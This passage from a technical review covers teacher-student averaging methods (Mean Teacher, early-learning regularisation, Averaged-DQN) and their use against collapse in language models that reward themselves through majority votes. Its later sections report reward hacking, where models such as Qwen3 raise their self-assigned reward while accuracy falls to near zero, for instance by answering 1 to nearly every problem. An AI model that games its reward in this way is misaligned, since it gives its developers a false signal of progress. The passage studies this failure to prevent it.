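The slow targets became a problem with large datasets, and for data that arrives as a stream they made the method unworkable. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, solved this by averaging the network's weights instead of its predictions. Their consistency loss is

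$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x,\theta',\eta') - f(x,\theta,\eta)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $f$ gives the predicted probabilities for image $x$, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the student and the teacher, and $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are their separate random shifts and dropout. A classification loss on the labelled images comes on top. Gradient descent changes only the student. After every step, the teacher's weights move a little towards the student's by the exponential moving average, so new learning reaches the targets at once instead of a pass later.

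The table gives error rates in per cent for the same 13-layer network under three kinds of training.

| Images and labels | Labels only | Π-model | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 250 labels | 27.77 | 9.69 | 4.35 |
| SVHN, 500 labels | 16.88 | 6.83 | 4.18 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 12.32 | 4.95 | 3.95 |
| SVHN, all labels | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 labels | 46.43 | 27.36 | 21.55 |
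| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 20.66 | 13.20 | 12.31 |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 5.82 | 6.06 | 5.94 |

Tarvainen and Valpola evaluated all three methods with averaged weights. The advantage over the Π-model therefore comes mainly from better targets during training, and can't be due to smoothing the final network.

Averaging helped most where labels were scarcest. On SVHN, it more than halved the error with 250 labels but made no difference with all the labels. The 0.89-point gain on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels is less certain, because the two research teams' versions of the Π-model differ by 0.84 points and temporal ensembling had already reached an error of 12.16 per cent. Without random shifts and flips, Mean Teacher had a slightly higher error than the Π-model on the same task, at 17.74 against 17.08 per cent. Changing the network made a far larger difference, with Mean Teacher on a modern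 residual network reducing the error to 6.28 per cent.

More unlabelled data also narrowed the gap. With 500 labels on SVHN, the Π-model's error was 2.65 percentage points higher than Mean Teacher's. An extra 100,000 unlabelled images reduced the difference to 1.47 points, and 500,000 reduced it to 0.80. This is probably because random errors in the targets cancel across many images as well as across many moments of training. If so, a developer with a noisy judge and plenty of questions has less to gain from averaging the judge over time. Neither more questions nor averaging over time would help with an error that the judge makes on every similar question.

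The SVHN experiments used a decay of 0.99 for the first 40,000 steps and 0.999 afterwards, which lengthened the half-life of a student's contribution from about 69 steps to about 690. Early in training, the student improves fast, so a teacher averaged over many steps would reproduce the mistakes of much worse versions of the student. Later the student changes slowly, so an old version is nearly as good as a new one, and a longer average removes more noise. The lower early decay helped the runs with 250 labels converge reliably. Good values of the decay spanned only about a factor of ten, and performance fell off quickly outside that range.

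This schedule assumes that later students are better than earlier ones, which was a safe assumption in these experiments because of the labels. If a self-judging model started out fair and grew lenient, an average with a short memory would discard its better judgments first.

A further experiment found that an averaged teacher still needed the random disturbances. Performance was passable only with either dropout or random shifts of the images, so much of what the student learned came from having to match the teacher on an altered view of the same image.

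### Confirmation bias

Tarvainen and Valpola designed their teacher to counter confirmation bias, the danger that a model keeps learning its own mistakes. If the targets it generates have too much weight in the loss, the model is penalized more for disagreeing with them than for misclassifying the labelled images, and it stops learning anything new.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured confirmation bias in the simplest setting, where the network's latest predictions after each pass became the labels for the next, without averaging over earlier passes. The network's certainty on the images it got wrong rose sharply during training. Learning from its own labels also apparently made the network less accurate. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, its test error was 52.44 per cent, compared with 43.64 per cent for a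 network that ignored the unlabelled images.

They then tried two remedies. One is mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, with labels blended to match, and makes it less confident. The other puts at least 16 images with true labels in every batch of 100. With 500 labels in the dataset, a batch would otherwise contain only about one such image.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
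|---|---|---|
| Own predictions as labels | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

After adding dropout and more varied alterations of the images, Arazo and colleagues reached a test error of 8.80 per cent with 500 labels. They report 27.45 per cent for Mean Teacher on the same type of network. The two methods differ in several ways, but the improvement did not come from averaging over a longer period. Making the network less confident and training it on true labels more often dealt with confirmation bias better than averaging over time had.

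Their loss also contains two terms that act on the predictions as a whole. One pushes each prediction towards a single class, and the other keeps the classes about equally common, as the researchers knew they were in these datasets. When they strengthened the first and weakened the second, the error with 500 labels rose to 83.96 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for guessing. So a self-labelling network can fail almost completely, even with some true labels in the loss, if the loss pushes hard enough towards confident predictions.

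Errors made early in training matter more than later ones. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) gave a network extra pseudo-labels, obtained by clustering the images, at different stages of training. These helped more when they were added earlier, because the network's own labels are least accurate at the start. The bias in the network's labels was also more severe when there were fewer true labels.

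### Early-learning regularisation

When some training labels are wrong, a network's predictions can be more accurate halfway through training than at the end. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 after changing 40 per cent of the labels at random. At first it predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but it later memorised the wrong labels.

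This happens because each example pushes on the weights in proportion to $p - y$, the predicted probabilities minus the label. At the start, the network has learned nothing, so all the examples push about equally hard. Since most labels are correct, the combined push points in the right direction. Once the network predicts the correctly labelled examples well, their $p - y$ shrinks towards zero. The mislabelled examples still push at full strength, so they dominate the combined push. Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points.

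Their remedy makes use of the early phase. For each example it keeps a running average $t$ of past predictions, as in temporal ensembling, and adds to the usual loss a term that rewards agreement with it:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1-\langle p_i, t_i\rangle\right),$$

where $\langle p_i,t_i\rangle$ multiplies the two sets of class probabilities entry by entry and adds up the results. The nearer this agreement gets to 1, the further the logarithm falls.

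Suppose a picture of a cat is labeled "dog" and these are the only two classes. The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, and its running average for "cat" is 0.9. In the usual loss, the coefficient for "cat" is $0.8-0=0.8$, and a positive coefficient makes that answer less likely. The added term contributes −0.49 at $\lambda=1$ and −1.48 at $\lambda=3$, the setting for CIFAR-10. With $\lambda=3$, the total is −0.68, so the network moves further towards "cat" despite the label.

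The same arithmetic applies when the early prediction is wrong. If the correct label is "cat" but the running average gives "dog" 0.9 and the network gives it 0.8, the coefficient for "cat" is +0.68, and training moves the network away from the correct label. The method preserves the network's early predictions whether or not they are correct, so it improves accuracy only if those predictions are right more often than the labels they override.

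In the experiments, they usually were. The table shows percentage accuracy with ordinary training and with the added term. Wrong labels could be any class in the uniform setting, but depended on the true class in the class-dependent setting, which the researchers regard as more realistic.

| Images and wrong labels | Ordinary training | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 81.88 | 89.15 |
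| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 53.82 | 73.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 80.11 | 90.12 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 48.20 | 68.28 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 42.74 | 73.26 |

The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, where accuracy rose from 69.10 to 72.87 per cent. This dataset contains a million pictures from shopping websites, an estimated 38.5 per cent of them mislabelled. Real labelling errors may follow patterns that a network learns early, along with the correct labels.

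The most relevant result for AI judges comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what it contributed. Liu and colleagues kept the running average but dropped the added term. The averaged targets eventually fitted the wrong labels, and their accuracy fell, because with a decay of 0.7 the last ten passes supply 97 per cent of the average and the early phase soon has little influence on it. Averaging delays the memorisation by a few passes, and only a loss that constrains the network itself prevents it.

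The form of that loss matters too, because a more familiar penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the prediction and the average, did not work. With a large weight on this penalty, the network first fitted its early predictions, right or wrong, and later memorised the wrong labels anyway. The average lags behind the prediction, so when the network becomes correctly confident about an example, the penalty pulls its prediction back toward the average.

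A second ablation showed a larger benefit from averaging, especially when the training signal was noisier. In an extended version of the method, the researchers computed the targets from either a network with averaged weights or the current one. With 80 per cent of labels wrong, averaged weights added between 4 and 7 percentage points, depending on the other components. With 40 per cent wrong, they added between 0.2 and 2.

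Four students later repeated the experiment in *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues, 2021). They found that the method raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.82 to 71.10 per cent when a fifth of the labels were wrong. With clean labels, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 75.34 to 73.66 per cent.

The students also applied it to product pictures from CDON, a Swedish online shop. CDON estimated that sellers had put 10 to 20 per cent of products in the wrong category. The students' best model, which also used a different optimiser, agreed with the sellers' category for 93.4 per cent of the test products. If CDON's estimate held for these products, a perfect classifier would agree only 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The students had no corrected labels to test against, so the score could mean either that sellers had categorised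 these products more accurately than average or that the model had learned to reproduce their mistakes.

### Averaged-DQN

Reinforcement learning arrived at the same idea in 2016. The deep Q-network, or DQN, learns to play video games by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Its training target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward that the game has just paid out, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The second part of the target is the network's own estimate. To stop the target from moving with every step, DQN takes that estimate from an older copy of the network, which it replaces every 10,000 steps. Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, used the average of the last $K$ copies.

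Noise is especially harmful here because the target takes a maximum. Suppose four actions are equally good, and each estimate is off by a random amount of up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The highest of the four estimates is then too high by $0.6\,\varepsilon$ on average. Training passes this overestimate back to the previous situation, where another maximum adds to it. Averaging several copies reduces the noise and therefore the overestimate.

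Averaging reduces the bias in this case because the overestimate comes from picking the highest of several noisy numbers, and averaging makes them less noisy. A bias common to all checkpoints would still remain. Training that favours the answers a noisy judge scored highest leads to the same kind of overestimate, so averaging a judge could reduce that part of its error too.

Anschel and colleagues tested three Atari games, with seven training runs each. The figures are average scores.

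| Game | Random play | DQN | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 245 | 382 | 382 | not tested |
| Seaquest | 68 | 3,775 | 5,740 | 9,962 | 10,475 |
| Asterix | 210 | 196 | 6,960 | 8,008 | 8,365 |

On Asterix, ordinary DQN ended up worse than random play, and averaging prevented this. On Breakout, averaging five copies reduced the standard deviation between runs from 124.5 to 20.2. Estimated values fell as scores rose, as expected if overestimation had been the problem. Giving recent copies more weight did not improve the results.

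The researchers also calculated that, for a simple chain of situations, averaging $K$ copies cuts the variance of the estimates to less than $1/K$ of its original value. Training $K$ separate networks cuts it to exactly $1/K$. Averaging past copies would do better because each averaged target already builds on earlier averages. But the calculation assumes that the copies' errors are unrelated, and each copy was trained from the one before it, so the errors are probably correlated and the true reduction is probably smaller. In a small grid world where the researchers could compute the correct values exactly, averaging past copies did produce less overestimation than training separate networks.

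### What the labels and rewards contributed

All of these methods included some ground truth in the loss. Temporal ensembling and Mean Teacher kept a term for human labels. Early-learning regularisation started from labels that were mostly right, or at least right more often than they gave any one wrong class. Averaged-DQN averaged the network's estimates but took its rewards from the game.

Without that source, the formulas no longer favour a correct solution. A network that gives the same answer to every image has a consistency loss of zero, the lowest possible value, and averaging the predictions of many such networks still gives the same answer for every image. Similarly, if $r$ is removed from the DQN target, the only bounded estimates that satisfy it are zero for every action. A self-judging language model starts with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, but if it trains only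 on its own judgments, no term in the loss corrects it if it begins to lose that knowledge.

Some of this evidence is encouraging for developers who can check a small share of their training signals against an outside source. In the SVHN experiment, Mean Teacher worked with 250 labels for 73,257 images, or one label for every 293. Each batch of 100 included one labelled image, so the student was trained on each label about 720 times over 180,000 steps. Training that mixes self-judged tasks with tasks a program can check is closer to this arrangement than training a model only on its own votes.

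Image classifiers can learn a lot from a few labels because of how images are distributed. Ouali and colleagues describe this condition as the cluster assumption, which says that examples in the same cluster tend to belong to the same class, so the boundary between classes should run through regions with few examples. One labelled horse then helps to identify many similar photographs. Answers to hard questions don't cluster so neatly by correctness. A proof with one wrong sign is nearly identical to the correct proof, and a persuasive but misleading essay may resemble an error-free one. Training a model to judge similar answers consistently could therefore lead it to judge wrong answers as correct.

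The kind of error also differs. A network learns correct labels before random label noise because the noise has no pattern, but a judge that prefers long answers makes errors with a very simple pattern, which a student could learn as early as anything else. The class-dependent noise in Liu and colleagues' experiments comes closest to this, although most of the labels there were still correct.

All of these results concern accuracy and training stability. None of the studies tested whether averaged targets preserve the values developers intended.

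### Mean Teacher in 2025 and 2026

Mean Teacher quickly spread beyond its original setting. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (2017) applied it to cases where the labels come from one collection of images and the model has to work on another. Researchers still use Mean Teacher in nearly its original form nine years after its publication. *Uncertainty-Aware Semi-Supervised Framework with Supervised Contrastive Learning for Sugarcane Leaf Disease Detection* (2026) trains a student on labelled and unlabelled photographs of leaves, with an EMA teacher supplying the pseudo-labels. *Uncertainty-aware Semi-supervised Ensemble Teacher Framework for Multilingual Depression Detection* (2025) applies the same scheme, including the use of labelled data, to text in several languages.

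Other recent versions add a filter to the average. In *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2026), the student ignores pseudo-labels that the teacher is not confident enough about. The teacher also sees only lightly altered images, which makes its labels more reliable, while the student has to match those labels on heavily altered images. This addresses noise well but offers little protection against confirmation bias, since the networks of Arazo and colleagues grew more certain of their wrong answers as training went on.

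*Adaptive Knowledge Transferring with Switching Dual-Student Framework for Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes a different extension, which controls how much the student contributes to the average, because a badly trained student can still damage the teacher late in the run. It applies a factor of $e^{-\lambda\,\text{loss}}$ to the student's contribution, so a student with a high loss changes the teacher less. With $\lambda=1$, a loss of 2 gives a factor of 0.14 and a loss of 0.1 gives 0.90. This works only if the loss reflects real mistakes. If the loss only measured agreement with the teacher, the contribution of a student that had confidently adopted the teacher's errors would hardly be reduced.

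Mean Teacher is also well established as a way to keep training a deployed model on new, unlabelled data. *GMM-COMET* (2026) builds on it for that purpose, on the grounds that smoothing the student's noisy updates limits the accumulation of errors. Both the student and the teacher start as copies of a model already trained for its task on labelled data.

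## Does a slowly updated teacher stop a self-rewarding model from collapsing?

Language models that train on their own majority votes often improve for a while and then collapse, with accuracy falling while the reward they give themselves stays high or rises. In two sets of experiments on mathematics problems, a slowly updated teacher prevented the collapse for as long as the runs lasted. Teachers that never change have also prevented it, so the protection seems to come mainly from not letting the current student label its own answers. Updating the teacher mostly adds accuracy, because its labels improve along with the student. Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy and training stability, and only one experiment measured safety.

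### Why majority-vote rewards collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the collapse with a small mathematical model. Suppose the language model answers a yes-or-no question three times, answering yes with probability $p$ each time, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward of 1. A yes earns the reward unless both other answers are no, which gives it a probability of $1-(1-p)^2$ of being rewarded. A no earns the reward unless both other answers are yes, which gives it a probability of $1-p^2$. The first probability minus the second is $2p-1$.

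The update acts on the log-odds of yes, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A rewarded yes raises $z$ in proportion to $1-p$, and a rewarded no lowers it in proportion to $p$. Weighting each push by how often it occurs gives the average push, or drift:

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

At $p=0.6$, a yes earns the reward 84 per cent of the time and a no 64 per cent, so the drift is $F = 0.24 \times 0.2 = 0.048$ and yes becomes more likely. At $p=0.4$, the two percentages swap and $F=-0.048$. The calculation does not use the correct answer, so if that answer is yes, training helps at 0.6 and does equal harm at 0.4. With groups of three answers, group relative policy optimisation multiplies the drift by $\sqrt 2$, which changes the speed of training but not its direction.

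If each question were trained separately, the model would become certain of the answer it already preferred, and its majority answers would stay as accurate as before. In practice, the result can be far worse. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, came to answer 1 to nearly every mathematics problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent, about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

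Ding attributes this to the weights that questions share. In the model, the log-odds for question $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ affects only that question, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In a language model, $v$ might be a formatting habit or a tendency to give a particular number.

Suppose question A starts with a 0.6 probability of yes and question B with 0.4. Their drifts are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in $v$. Now let random noise in $v$ raise both probabilities by 0.05, to 0.65 and 0.45. The drifts become +0.068 and −0.025, which average +0.022, so the noise has produced a further push towards yes, which will produce another. If the model had started confident, at 0.9 and 0.1, the same kind of disturbance would have produced a small push back. Questions with probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79 amplify a shared shift, and those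 outside this range dampen it.

The outcome is a race. Each question gradually becomes more certain of its own answer and leaves the unstable range, but its own parameter $u_i$ receives only one part in $N$ of the training signal when there are $N$ questions. The shared parameter receives all of it. More questions therefore mean slower individual progress and more time for the shared shift to grow. Ding derives a critical number of questions,

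$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^\star/F(a)\right]},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random shift, $F(a)$ the drift at the start and $F^\star = 0.096$ the largest possible drift. In simulations, the transition came where the numerator was about 2.6. With that value and $\lambda = 0.1$, questions that start at 0.6 or 0.4 would collapse together once there are more than about 375 of them. Doubling $\lambda$ reduces the number to about 94.

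In Ding's simulations, the majority answer was initially correct on 80 per cent of the questions. In the runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer to every question when half the correct answers are yes. The theory also fits the finding by He and colleagues that label-free training was stable with up to 128 problems but showed reward hacking with 512 or more.

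A small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, gave mixed results. It had to decide which half of a six-digit sequence had the larger sum. When Ding built the network so that no change could push all its answers the same way, it never collapsed. When Ding made such a change possible again, the collapse returned. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but measurements on the untrained network predicted poorly which runs would fail. One network that should have been stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

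The Transformer experiment also showed that a model can collapse without giving the same answer every time. Ding added a bonus for keeping yes and no equally common across questions. The answers stayed balanced, but they followed a pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance. A developer who checked only for repeated answers would have missed this failure.

In language models, the shared shift can be as simple as a habit in how the model fills in its final answer. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly works out a sum as 142 and then enters 0 as its answer. When the paper's Qwen3-4B-Base model collapsed during majority-vote training, its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fell from 73.4 to 2.8 per cent. Its score on a test of reasoning about computer code, which uses a different answer format,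 only went from 53.00 to 52.75, so the collapse had ruined the final answers but left most of the underlying ability in place.

### Labels from a fixed checkpoint

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied the collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model answered each question 32 times, and they used its most frequent answer as the label. They measured average accuracy on three sets of competition problems that were not in the training data. At its best, the model roughly doubled its starting accuracy with each of three training sets, and with two of them it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

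The third and largest training set, DAPO, had about 17,400 problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level reached by training with true answers, and then fell sharply. The reward and the model's distance from its starting point both jumped as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

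The timing supports the idea of a shared shift. Each step used 16 problems, so the model had trained on between 6,400 and 9,600 problems when its accuracy peaked. If the batches drew problems without repetition, as is usual, the decline began before any problem had come up twice, so a wrong vote on one problem could not yet have reinforced itself on that problem. The error must have spread between problems through the weights.

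In a run on only 30 problems, accuracy rose and then stayed level. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon gives the same answer every time it tries a given problem, so its rewards are all equal and the updates stop. In Ding's terms, each problem leaves the unstable range before the shared shift has grown.

They then removed the feedback by having the original model vote once on every problem and training the student on these fixed labels. Training remained stable and reached about the same performance as it had with the student's own changing votes. This setup is equivalent to using a teacher with a decay of 1, whose labels never improve.

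Ding's model has no teacher, but the same arithmetic shows why fixed labels help. Suppose the original model, with its starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, labels questions A and B by a majority vote of three. It labels A yes 64.8 per cent of the time and B yes 35.2 per cent. If $Q$ is the probability that the label is yes, the student's drift becomes $p(1-p)(2Q-1)$, and its direction depends only on the teacher. If noise again moves the student to 0.65 and 0.45, the drifts are +0.067 and −0.073. Their average is −0.003, so the labels slightly reverse the shared shift that self-voting would have amplified.

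An EMA teacher follows the student into such a shift after a delay. In the equations above, adding this delay slows the shift's growth but doesn't reverse it while the teacher's own predictions are still uncertain. An averaged teacher should therefore make collapse less likely and later, whereas fixed labels remove this particular cause of collapse.

Neither kind of teacher corrects a wrong majority vote. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the error of a model trained on majority-vote preferences, and the part of that limit caused by systematically wrong labels may not shrink with more training examples.

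*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. This could be one reason why Shafayat and colleagues saw the model collapse earlier on DAPO than on an easier training set, where collapse took more than two passes through the data. When they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by how strongly the model's votes agreed, the model kept improving through three passes. That matches Ding's prediction for confident models, although easier problems also have more accurate labels, which could explain the result too.

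A small number of labelled answers can also limit the damage. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, so a labelled sample of 1 per cent of DAPO was enough to show when to stop. Stopping then preserves the best checkpoint, but training cannot continue past it.

### A teacher that produces all the labels

In Co-rewarding-II, Zhang and colleagues replaced the student's vote with that of an EMA teacher. At each training step, the student writes eight answers to each of 128 questions. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, and the teacher then writes eight answers to each question. The teacher's most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label for the student's answers, and the update proceeds as in ordinary majority-vote training.

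The teacher also serves as the reference model that the training algorithm already keeps, so the method needs no additional network, but it needs twice as many answers.

The decay changes during the run. At step $k$ of $K$, it is

$$\alpha_k = 1 - \frac{\alpha_{\text{end}}-\alpha_{\text{start}}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right),$$

with $\alpha_{\text{start}}=0.99$ and $\alpha_{\text{end}}=0.9999$. The decay starts at about 0.99 and climbs towards 1, so the teacher follows the student fairly quickly at first and hardly at all by the end. (The formula ends at exactly 1 instead of 0.9999, which makes little difference.)

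The starting model's remaining share of the teacher is the product of all the decays. Since $1-\alpha_k$ averages 0.00495 over a run, this product is close to $e^{-0.00495K}$ after $K$ steps. The researchers trained for 300 to 330 steps on a version of DAPO with 14,109 English problems, which leaves 20 to 23 per cent of the starting model. On MATH, a set of 7,500 problems, they trained for 170 to 220 steps, which leaves 34 to 43 per cent.

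The teacher learns even less from the later student than those shares suggest. On DAPO, the final teacher contains about 80 per cent of the changes the student made at the start, about a quarter of those from halfway through, and only 4 per cent of those from three quarters of the way through. In the last part of the run, the student therefore trains on labels from a nearly frozen teacher. If the student had begun to collapse at that point, the teacher would barely have changed before the run ended.

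The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DAPO. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions.

| Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.82 | 20.93 | 3.75 |
| Student's own majority vote | 78.6 | 91.66 | 50.00 | 11.25 |
| Teacher that is never updated | 78.0 | 88.40 | 51.66 | 15.94 |
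| Slowly updated teacher | 80.6 | 94.01 | 54.37 | 16.35 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 87.19 | 61.75 | 24.58 |

The student's own vote does fairly well in the main comparison because its scores seem to come from before the collapse. For the 4-billion-parameter model, at least, they are identical to the scores that Zhang and colleagues label as pre-collapse elsewhere. The table therefore compares the slow teacher with a baseline that was stopped before it collapsed. The gap would have been much larger if the baseline had kept training.

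Training with the slow teacher raised the model's MATH500 score by 8.2 points, compared with 14.2 points for training with true answers. The slow teacher's advantage on GSM8K is probably less impressive than it looks. The untrained model solved 72 per cent of the harder problems in MATH500 but failed nearly three quarters of the school word problems in GSM8K, so its low GSM8K score probably reflects badly formatted answers, and a model can learn the expected format without accurate labels.

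The comparison with the frozen teacher is the most useful, because it changes only whether the teacher is updated. Updating it raised the MATH500 score by 2.6 points and the GSM8K score by 5.6. The MATH500 difference is 13 problems and could be luck. But Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with another training set and another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and measured eight benchmarks each time. The updated teacher did better in 29 of the 32 comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one. The direction is consistent, although the margins were often small and results on different benchmarks for the same trained model are not independent.

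Label accuracy explains the gain. Accuracy rose steadily with the updated teacher and hardly changed with the frozen one. With the student's own votes, it rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. For the 4-billion-parameter model, about 25 per cent of the frozen teacher's labels were correct throughout. Training can tolerate wrong labels to some extent, because when none of the student's eight answers match a wrong label, all the rewards and advantages are zero and the label has no effect.

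Zhang and colleagues also tried a different source of disagreement. In Co-rewarding-I, another language model rewords each question, and the student's majority answer to one version serves as the label for the other. Training stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO, whereas with the slow teacher it was stable on both. A habit such as always entering 0 would affect the student's answers to both wordings equally, but it would affect an old copy of the student only later, which makes old copies a better check on this kind of error.

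### A vote shared between student and teacher

In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined the student's and teacher's answers in one vote. They had first reproduced the collapse in several models using Shafayat and colleagues' method. Taking more answers per question delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, since extra votes cannot correct a wrong preference.

M-GRPO takes 32 answers to each question, 24 from the student and 8 from an EMA teacher. A filter removes answers that the model generated with unusually little uncertainty. For this it computes the entropy of each answer, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible tokens. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the entropies lie, the filter drops any answer with an entropy below

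$$Q_1 - 0.75\,(Q_3-Q_1).$$

The most common remaining answer becomes the label for the student's remaining answers. After the student's update, the teacher moves slightly towards the student.

This gives the teacher much less influence than it has in Co-rewarding-II. Suppose there are only two answers and the filter removes nothing. If 17 of the student's 24 votes go to one answer, the other gets 7 from the student and at most 8 from the teacher, so it loses 17 to 15. The teacher can change the label only when no more than two thirds of the student's answers agree, so it can correct a student that is starting to drift on a closely divided question, but not one that is already confident.

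The teacher may also keep very little of the starting model. Bai and colleagues give 0.99 as an example of a suitable decay. They used eight questions per step, so one pass through the 7,500 training problems of MATH takes about 940 steps. At that decay, less than 0.01 per cent of the starting model would be left after one pass, and the teacher would effectively be a delayed copy of the student.

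The results for Qwen3-4B-Base are nevertheless good. The figures below are accuracies in per cent. GPQA is a science test that includes GPQA Diamond as a subset, and LiveCode tests programming.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | GPQA | LiveCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.50 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 34.41 | 29.91 | 9.61 |
| Student's vote, best checkpoint | 79.20 | 12.50 | 11.67 | 38.26 | 35.04 | 19.69 |
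| Student's vote, last checkpoint | 47.50 | 7.50 | 8.75 | 28.54 | 25.89 | 16.12 |
| Shared vote, last checkpoint | 79.70 | 12.50 | 13.33 | 37.94 | 37.72 | 27.12 |
| Shared vote and filter, last checkpoint | 79.75 | 14.58 | 14.17 | 39.65 | 35.49 | not given |

The paper's table mislabels the row for the shared vote without the filter, giving it the same name as the baseline's last checkpoint. The row almost certainly belongs to M-GRPO, because the text reports that M-GRPO gains 7.43 points on LiveCode, which is exactly the difference between 27.12 and 19.69. Two other figures in the text don't match the tables. M-GRPO's reported 40.09 per cent on GPQA appears in none of them, and its reported gain on AIME 2024 is 2.92 points, where the table implies 2.08.

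With the row corrected, the table separates the teacher's effect from the filter's. The baseline ended at 47.50 per cent on MATH500. Adding the teacher's votes raised the final score to 79.70, and adding the filter as well raised it to 79.75, so the teacher accounts for nearly all of the recovery. The filter raised the AIME 2024 score by about 2 points, which is only five more correct answers out of 240, and lowered the general GPQA score by a similar amount. Bai and colleagues do not report a run with the filter and no teacher, so the filter alone might also have prevented the collapse.

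The comparison with the baseline's best checkpoint favours the baseline in two ways. Choosing that checkpoint required measuring its accuracy, which a developer without true answers could not do. The checkpoint also comes from a run with 64 answers per question, while M-GRPO used 32. With 32 answers, the baseline's best score was 74.05. But its best scores did not rise steadily with the number of answers, and reached only 76.2 with 128, so differences of a few points between these runs may be chance, unlike the fall to 47.50.

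M-GRPO's success with so few teacher votes suggests that even a short delay can interrupt the feedback before the student becomes confident in a shared wrong answer. The runs don't show whether the teacher would eventually collapse too.

### Teachers that see more than the student

In self-distillation, a student learns from a copy of itself that has additional information, such as the solution to the problem. Because the labels draw on this outside information, a poor result is less likely to come from a wrong majority. Several groups have compared an EMA teacher with a frozen one.

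Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show the teacher an expert's answer as an example. The student sees only the question and writes its own answer. Each token $y_t$ of that answer then has an implicit reward,

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ the expert's answer and $y_{<t}$ the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the reward is +1.61. If the teacher gives it only 0.02, the reward is −1.61. The student thus gets detailed feedback on its own text without a vote or a separate reward model.

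The teacher performs much better with the example. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of the problems by itself and all of them with the examples. The researchers read 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in each, so the teacher was not merely copying.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared three teachers. Training diverged when the current student, with the example added, served as the teacher. Training with a frozen teacher was stable but produced a weaker student, and an EMA teacher gave the best results. *ReTeach* (2026), which has the model reflect on failed attempts and try again, likewise found that a frozen teacher improved Qwen3-8B on physics questions, but less than an EMA teacher.

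*LoopRPT* (2026) reports a similar ranking for models that can repeat an internal computation several times before producing a token. Without a teacher, the model learned to stop the computation early, and its accuracy collapsed. A fixed teacher prevented this, and an EMA teacher gave better results still. But removing the teacher also removed the penalty for diverging from it, so the experiment does not show whether the teacher or the penalty prevented the collapse.

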